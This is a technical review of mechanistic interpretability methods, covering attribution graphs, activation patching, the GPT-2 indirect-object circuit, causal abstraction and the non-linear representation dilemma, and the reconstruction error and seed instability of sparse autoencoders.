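One graph fails to explain why Haiku refuses a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the graph does not show what activated the refusal features. This gap is serious because anyone checking a model for dangerous behaviour would be especially interested in unusual prompts, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active unless something such as a famous name suppresses them. When the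 model invents an answer, the important fact may be that these features were inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted order was exactly right. In another test, they made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries, which reproduce the activations better, were no more faithful on this test and may have been slightly less so. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that a transcoder works like the model.

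The cross-layer design can change the apparent mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produce a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merges them into features in the first layer. The average path length in its graph is 2.3, compared with 3.7 for the separate transcoders. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. If the original model also works this way, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model reaches the answer.

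The team that built the method made these measurements on models whose weights Anthropic has not published, so outsiders cannot repeat them on the same models. The correlation of 0.72 is an average over all the features in a graph, so an explanation of a particular answer still needs its own test.

### From one prompt to every prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt. The activations in it, the attention shares and the error terms may all be different on the next. But part of the connection between two features never changes. A source feature always writes the same vectors and the target always reads the same direction, so the direct connection through the residual stream has a fixed strength:

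$$V_{st} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t} \right\rangle.$$

Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. In the table above, the Texas feature's weight of 1.5 is a virtual weight, but the capital feature's 0.6 is not, because it depends on a head's attention on that particular input. A complete list of virtual weights would be something like a wiring diagram of the replacement model, valid for every input.

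Most of that diagram is hard to read because of interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with at most a few thousand dimensions, so almost every feature overlaps slightly with almost every other. If a feature writes in a random direction in 1,000 dimensions and 10 million others read random directions, about ten of them will overlap with it by more than 0.15 by chance. A real connection could easily be weaker than that. If two features are never active on the same text, an accidental connection between them doesn't affect what the model does, but you can't tell this from the weight alone.

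In the research model, for example, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, they checked which pairs of features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together.

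They therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) removed many of the unrelated features from the game feature's list. It also gave high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights, so the result depends heavily on the statistics of the text. Worse, if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, and the formula gives this important connection a score of zero.

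Restricting the features to a narrow subject works better. The researchers kept only the 2,931 features in the research model that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 addition prompts, and found that most of the connections made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. These connections cover far more than one answer, but they apply only to addition and only to the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues call globally valid units and connections the "North Star" of circuit research and say their own graphs fall short of it.

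### Why the model attends where it does

Fixing the attention shares makes the calculations linear, but it leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph accounts for this with an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it cannot show why the model attended to that word rather than another.

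Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If one writes each stream as a sum of features with activations $a$ and directions $v$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

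The index $i$ runs over features at the attending position, and $j$ runs over features at the position it attends to. The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 feature pairs, but researchers can sort them by size. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph to find which heads to examine.

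In the Sally example, the heads respond to pairs of features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. A separate group of heads had already passed the first "Sally" the information that the preceding word was "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues scaled down the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" in about 3–10% of the heads, and only where it affects attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

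The researchers could also explain how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Attention heads attend to the right option because a "correct answer" feature is active on it. When the researchers suppressed this feature on option B and added it to A or C, the model switched its answer to that option.

The extra detail has drawbacks. To keep the number of possible routes through the heads manageable, Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs on the residual stream. Contributions through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so an explanation of an MLP step may hold only very close to the prompt in question. The method also explains the attention scores before the softmax, but each position's final share of attention depends on the scores of all the other positions too.

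The problem was still open about six months later, when Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Lee and colleagues look for a few small groups of directions in which queries and keys match, instead of listing pairs of dictionary features.

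### Circuits made of neurons

The transcoder is the source of the error terms and of much of the doubt about faithfulness. Arora and colleagues avoid it by building circuits from the model's own MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues, all affiliated with Transluce, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". They scored a circuit by setting every neuron outside it to its average activation and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained:

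$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verbs. If the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron at its average and 4.8 with only the circuit working normally, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, in which they set the circuit's neurons to their averages and left the rest alone. For a perfect circuit, the model's preference should then fall all the way to the level with every neuron averaged.

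About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. Earlier work had needed much larger circuits partly because it used the coordinates of the MLP's output as its units. These are coordinates of the residual stream, and they are arbitrary because that space can be rotated. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the improvement came from a better estimate of each neuron's importance, which treats the nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers on the given input, much as Ameisen and colleagues treat attention. Arora and colleagues use this approximation only to choose the neurons, and evaluate the circuit in the unmodified model.

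They also repeated the Dallas study in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Small groups of neurons corresponded to individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering those neurons could change the answer. This result independently supports the two-step explanation, since it comes from a different team, a different model and different units, but it does not test whether Anthropic's transcoder is faithful to Haiku.

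Whether neurons can replace transcoders is less clear. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, and mainly on simple grammar. Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with transcoders, after setting weak neuron activations to zero, and the transcoders did substantially better on their measures of interpretability and graph quality. Subject-verb agreement may also need far fewer parts of a language model than most other tasks. And the 200 neurons are sufficient only while the attention heads work as usual, so the circuit leaves out how information about whether the subject is singular or plural reaches the position of the verb.

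## Testing an explanation by intervening on the model

Arora and colleagues tested whether their 200 neurons were sufficient for the behaviour, meaning that the neurons could produce it on their own, and whether they were necessary, meaning that it would disappear without them. Most tests of mechanistic explanations are versions of these two experiments, and the results depend a good deal on how researchers neutralise a part of the model.

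### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest ablation sets a part's activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value. If an attention head adds about 5 to some coordinate on every prompt, later layers will have been trained to work with that 5, and removing it may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts and so removes only the information that varies between those prompts.

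Activation patching takes the replacement from one particular prompt instead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three steps:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in".
2. Store the activation of one part, such as an attention head.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but with the stored activation in place of that part's own.

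If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part carries enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

Patching can also go in the other direction, destroying information instead of supplying it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) distinguish four designs in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. A clean prompt is one on which the model does the task, and a corrupt prompt is a similar one without the crucial information.

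| Prompt | Change | Result if the circuit is right | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Clean | Ablate everything else | The behaviour survives | Sufficiency |
| Corrupt | Patch clean activations into the circuit | The behaviour returns | Sufficiency |
| Corrupt | Patch clean activations into everything else | The behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

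Ablating every connection outside the circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than patching clean activations into it. After patching, the clean signal can leave the circuit and travel through connections that the explanation doesn't mention, which ablation prevents.

Barez and colleagues turn the two properties into scores. If $M$ measures how well the model performs the behaviour, then for a set of parts $S$

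$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S)}{M(\text{full model})}.$$

They recommend comparing both scores with those of randomly chosen parts of the same size, since removing enough of anything will damage a model.

As with single weights, ablating one of two redundant heads has no effect. Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that matter, because if a task needs two heads, patching a clean activation into only one of them does nothing.

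### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The best-known case is a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. On sentences like this, it gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

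Three steps are enough to solve the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to look for heads that carry out these steps. They used path patching, which changes a head's activation only along its routes to chosen later parts of the model. "Name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. "S-inhibition" heads rely on earlier heads that detect the repeated name, and keep the name movers from attending to "John", the subject. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

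To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three names, none repeated. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

To test whether the name movers were necessary, Wang and colleagues removed them all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over. They suspect that these backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Someone who saw only the 5% drop might have concluded that the name movers do nothing.

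A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so a good faithfulness score does not show that an explanation includes everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore added a criterion called completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The full circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one group at a time. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

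The explanation also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

The explanation's best support is probably a prediction about new sentences. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model chose the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

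### Why the score depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the score rose substantially. At the token positions named in the explanation, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model did. The score fell when they patched from single prompts instead of using an average, and also when they ablated at every token position.

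Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in the real data. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the 87% describes the circuit's average performance much better than its performance on a typical prompt.

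Some of this sensitivity arises because the two ablations remove different information. The reference sentences all call for a name, so mean ablation preserves whatever makes the model output a name at all. Zero ablation removes that too, so a circuit must include it to pass the test. The choice of ablation therefore determines whether the circuit explains why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John" or why it wrote "Mary" rather than "the".

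Miller and colleagues also showed this on transformers whose mechanism is known because they were built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. In one such model, which computes the proportion of x's so far in a text, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. These are the same in every text, so patching from another text changes nothing and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, and under that test the connection is essential. An earlier study had concluded that three automated search methods failed to recover the true circuit, but the methods were based on patching and the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, as the third already did. With a matching reference circuit, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

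### Causal abstraction

A list of heads does not specify an algorithm, even if it passes every ablation test. Causal abstraction is a framework that defines when an algorithm describes a network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks from earlier work on causal models.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $s = a+b$ and then adds $c$. The hypothesis must include an alignment, which specifies the activations that carry $s$. This two-step algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing $s$ in the algorithm and making the corresponding change to those activations always lead to matching results.

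An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a base such as (1, 2, 3) and a source such as (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, the source's first sum, $s$, is 4 + 5 = 9. Replacing the base's first sum with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, we run it on the source, store the activations that supposedly carry $s$, and patch them into a run on the base. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 12. This is a demanding prediction because neither input adds up to 12; the base adds up to 6 and the source to 15.

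One pair of inputs is not enough, however, as the table shows.

| What the patched activations really carry | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $a+b$ | 12 | 12 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 13 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 16 |

A network that adds $b$ and $c$ first would also produce 12 with the first source, since 1 + 11 = 12, so only the second source shows the difference. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

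A network may spread $s$ over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, looks for it by rotating the activations, swapping a few of the rotated coordinates, and rotating the result back. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

This procedure doesn't require researchers to explain how individual weights turn $a$ and $b$ into $s$. Reordering the neurons would move nearly every weight, but the network would still pass with a correspondingly changed alignment. So if causal abstraction works as intended, researchers can know a learned algorithm without reading most of the weights. Even then, the claim has limits. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that an IIA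 of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions performed, but that such scores are uncommon in practice.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment to be a rotation or otherwise simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, let the map between network and algorithm be any invertible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, for all interventions that swap in values from other inputs.

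The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can. Every layer's activations preserve all the information about the input, and for each output, every layer has some activation that produces it. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables, and it solves the task.

The reason is roughly that the map can do the computation itself. In the addition example, an arbitrary map could recover all three inputs from the activations and calculate $a+b$. After the swap, it could produce whatever activation makes the later layers output 12. The network would pass the test even if it had never added $a$ to $b$.

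The proof does not show that anyone could find such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues trained such maps using invertible neural networks. One experiment used a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and answers yes if the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the IIA for the obvious algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, as in Geiger and colleagues' original study. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% in a network with random weights.

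Another experiment used the indirect-object task with Pythia, a family of open language models. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names in the sentence. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, and they also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. The largest model tested, with 410 million weights, could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map its IIA was nearly 100% throughout training.

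A randomly initialised model has not learned to identify indirect objects, so its weights can't contain the algorithm in any useful sense. Its activations still preserve the words of the prompt, and the map presumably supplies the rest. But every map failed for the hypothesis that the small network first copies the first vector, with IIA staying near 50%. The researchers attributed this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

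This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that a network represents in a more complicated way, such as along a curve, but if they allow any map, they can confirm almost any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a middle ground between the two.

Rotations behaved more sensibly in the Pythia experiment. Their IIA rose roughly with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to count this as evidence for linear representations, but they say they cannot justify the inference formally, and they note that a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Another reason to start with rotations is that a transformer's heads and MLPs read the residual stream by matrix multiplication, so they can use information stored along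 a direction in one step. But several layers together can decode a more complicated representation, so this argument doesn't rule one out.

### Control through an unused pathway

Even a linear map can mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda show with a network that copies a number. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output, because the first has no connection to it and the second is always zero.

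For the input 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). We now patch in the value from the input 5 along the diagonal between the first two units. To match the input 5, the first unit should rise by 4 and the second should stay the same. But the patch can only move along the diagonal, so it raises both by 2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would have given the same output, but this patch left that unit unchanged. It changed the output because the first unit differs between the two inputs and the second unit affects the output.

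Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the position of the names in an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution. Patching the direction DAS found reduced the logit difference by an average of 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP did not reduce it. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 coordinates, so at least three-quarters of its activation dimensions cannot affect anything downstream. When the team removed the direction's component in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the nearby residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, and they consider it a faithful representation of the names' position.

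Wu and colleagues, who include Geiger, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about distributed representations. They applied the removal test to the third unit of the copying network, which clearly carries the signal. With the part that has no effect on the output removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. This objection depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the usual patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The suspicious diagonal then passes too, so the test can't distinguish it from the third unit in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions.

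The other objection is that the effect in GPT-2 is too small. Patching the direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They say they routinely see much higher values, such as 85% in one study. Makelov and colleagues answer that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so a part that moves the model halfway to the other name is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

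The result for the entire MLP is harder to dismiss. It means that either the direction uses a normally idle pathway or two pathways in the MLP normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely in so many layers, while Wu and colleagues think it would be an interesting discovery about the model. In either case, patching the direction changes the answer by a route that has little to do with how the model normally arrives at it. Researchers who want to explain the normal computation should therefore also patch the whole component and check whether the answer changes.

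### Safeguards against an empty explanation

Sutter and colleagues recommend restricting the map to linear functions when researchers have reason to believe that the model represents the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they say, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers debated the same trade-off earlier for probes and never settled it.

Testing on new inputs helps if the inputs are different enough. The non-linear maps for Pythia worked on new prompts as long as the names had appeared in training. When the test prompts contained only new names, interchange intervention accuracy was low. A map that correctly identified where the model represents the order of the names should work for any names, so this test revealed a failure that ordinary held-out prompts had missed.

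An untrained copy of the model is another useful control, as it was for SAEs. In the Pythia experiments, the eight-layer map scored just as well on the untrained model as on the trained one, so its high score is not evidence of what the model learned. The rotations scored lower early in training, which makes their later success more informative.

These controls also matter for benchmarks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models. One track tests how well methods find circuits, and the other tests how well they locate the variables of a given algorithm in a model's activations. DAS did best at locating variables, and SAE features did no better than neurons. DAS has an advantage because it is trained on the algorithm's answers, while SAEs are trained without information about the task.

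*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports results from a competition built on MIB. The circuit track scores a method by its faithfulness across circuits of different sizes, so a method can't win by including nearly the whole model. Combining several methods and discarding parts with unstable effects both worked well. On the other track, methods that used non-linear functions or MLPs improved substantially on earlier results. That may be real progress if models represent some variables non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues also used a more flexible map to find an algorithm in random weights, so the improvement means little unless the same methods do badly on an untrained model.

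Barez and colleagues propose evaluating mechanistic claims on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of prompts on which the identified parts have a meaningful effect |
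| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Ablation, isolation and effects on other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in their predictions of the model's behaviour |

Specificity deserves more attention than it usually gets. It is an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on control behaviours. If ablating a circuit lowers the target behaviour's score by 3 points and the scores of two unrelated control behaviours by half a point each, specificity is 3/4. Llama-7B's super weight would score very high on necessity for almost any behaviour but very low on specificity, because removing it would damage the control behaviours too.

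Barez and colleagues want researchers to report results on all five dimensions, including failures. They acknowledge that this takes substantial resources, that some of the thresholds lack a theoretical basis and that the human studies take time. They suggest random directions, principal components, single neurons and supervised probes as baselines. An untrained copy of the model would be a sensible fifth, because a flexible map could beat the other four on a trained model and do equally well on an untrained one.

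## What feature-level accounts leave out, and where they are not unique

The features in a learned dictionary never quite add up to the whole activation, and the missing part may belong to the mechanism a researcher wants to explain. A second dictionary trained on the same model may divide the activations differently, which makes it unclear whether the first one described the model or only one way of dividing it.

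### How large the missing part is

The usual measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), SAEs for a middle layer of GPT-2 score 0.108 if they keep 64 entries per token and 0.098 if they keep 80.

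A small share of the variance can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose an activation has length 10, and a component of length 1 along some direction determines whether the model refuses a request. An SAE that drops this component and reproduces everything else captures 99% of the squared length, but a model running on the reconstruction would stop refusing.

Researchers therefore also replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The result is called "loss recovered", where 0% is the loss after ablating the activation and 100% is the original model's loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results for SAEs of eight sizes trained on GPT-2. The largest, with 98,304 entries, recovers 98.0% if ablation means setting the activation to zero and 97.0% if it means setting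 the activation to its average.

The scale makes SAEs look better than they are, because ablating the whole residual stream at one layer is so destructive. If the original loss is 3 and the loss after ablation is 10, then 98% recovery means a loss of 3.14, and lowering a good model's loss by 0.14 can take a great deal of training. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that with their SAE's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the comparison is still a useful check on percentages in the high nineties.

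*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes Wes Gurnee's finding that an SAE's error harms a model's predictions more than a random vector of the same length does. Two follow-up studies it discusses used the difference between two real activations instead of a random vector, and the gap disappeared. So SAE errors may not be unusually harmful. A random vector may be a poor comparison, since most of it points in directions the model hardly uses.

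### Dark matter

Gao and colleagues also found that the error falls smoothly as dictionaries grow, but towards a level above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark call the unexplained part "dark matter". They tested how well a fixed matrix could predict the error $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$ in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

If a dictionary has no entry for a direction, the error on every token will contain the activation's component along that direction, and a matrix can recover this component from $x$. The predictable part of the error is therefore likely to contain features the SAE has not learned yet. The matrix explained 15–72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. The length of the error was easier to predict, with 70–95% of its variation explained, so one can tell from an activation roughly how badly the SAE will do on it without knowing exactly what it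 will miss.

Larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part of the error. With a fixed number of active entries, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, though it shrank somewhat in other layers. Large and small SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. If the trend in the middle layers continues, enlarging the dictionary will not remove the unpredictable error there.

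Engels and colleagues suspect that this remainder is not a sum of sparse features. They trained separate SAEs on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and the descriptions of its features were about five percentage points less accurate. These differences are in the expected direction but small. More importantly, both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so anyone tracing a circuit cannot dismiss the remainder as noise. A slower, more thorough search for the best entries for each token hardly reduced the remainder.

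More training data probably won't remove the predictable error either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens in three language models. The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered only slightly less of the loss than those trained on 500 million. The study did not separate the predictable error from the rest, so its result applies only to the total error.

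### The same data and different features

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Both had 32,768 entries and were trained on the same MLP of a small Pythia model, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Since the entries have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose paired each entry in one SAE with one in the other, using an algorithm that maximises the average similarity of the pairs. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

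Some of the features without a partner were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on predicting where the feature was active. The feature's closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. A researcher who trains one SAE and finds no feature for a concept has therefore learned little about whether another run would have found one.

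Gerasimov and colleagues, who offer the most detailed reply, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Around 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and around 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder vectors, used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and trained on the residual stream.

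Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the team removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features. The smaller damage is reassuring about a model's ordinary behaviour, but less so for someone looking for a rare trigger, since a feature that is seldom active contributes little to averages over ordinary text, however much it matters when it is active.

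Better training can make the features more consistent. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell with more training and levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. They found close matches for only 2% of features after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. An SAE therefore achieves good reconstruction long before its features stabilise.

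Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge to the same features once there is enough data. The conditions include that training comes close to the best possible dictionary and that all the best dictionaries contain the same features. If several different dictionaries are equally good, more data does not help to choose between them.

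The type of SAE matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared these four on GPT-2, each with roughly 60 active entries per token:

| How the SAE keeps few entries active | Variance unexplained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 16.7% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical top-$k$ (trained for several values of $k$ at once) | 12.4% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| Learned threshold for each entry | 11.6% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
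| Keep the 64 largest | 10.8% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most consistent SAE also leaves the most unexplained. Consistency can be misleading, too, when SAEs share a seed, since their features may match because of where training began, regardless of what the model represents. An earlier study matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 with good results, but Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team behind those SAEs that every one had started from the same seed.

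### Larger dictionaries do not find smaller atoms

Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into simpler ones). Comparing dictionaries trained with different random seeds tests uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

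One way to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to insert entries from a larger SAE into it. If the reconstruction improves, the entry adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. The larger SAEs had many entries of both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete. For example, an SAE with 1,536 entries had a feature for "make sure", while the 768-entry SAE had nothing similar.

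But a larger dictionary often only divides a feature that a smaller one already had, which researchers call feature splitting. In one case, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Barez and colleagues point out that splitting can help, as when a feature for "bank" becomes one for investment banks and one for river banks, but it can also merely produce detectors for particular words.

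A larger dictionary can also combine features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along perpendicular directions. Six entries can describe every coloured shape, and a blue square activates two of them at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" entry halfway between the two directions would activate at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstruct the blue square equally well, so if an SAE has room for nine entries, the penalty favours learning all nine combinations over the six simpler features.

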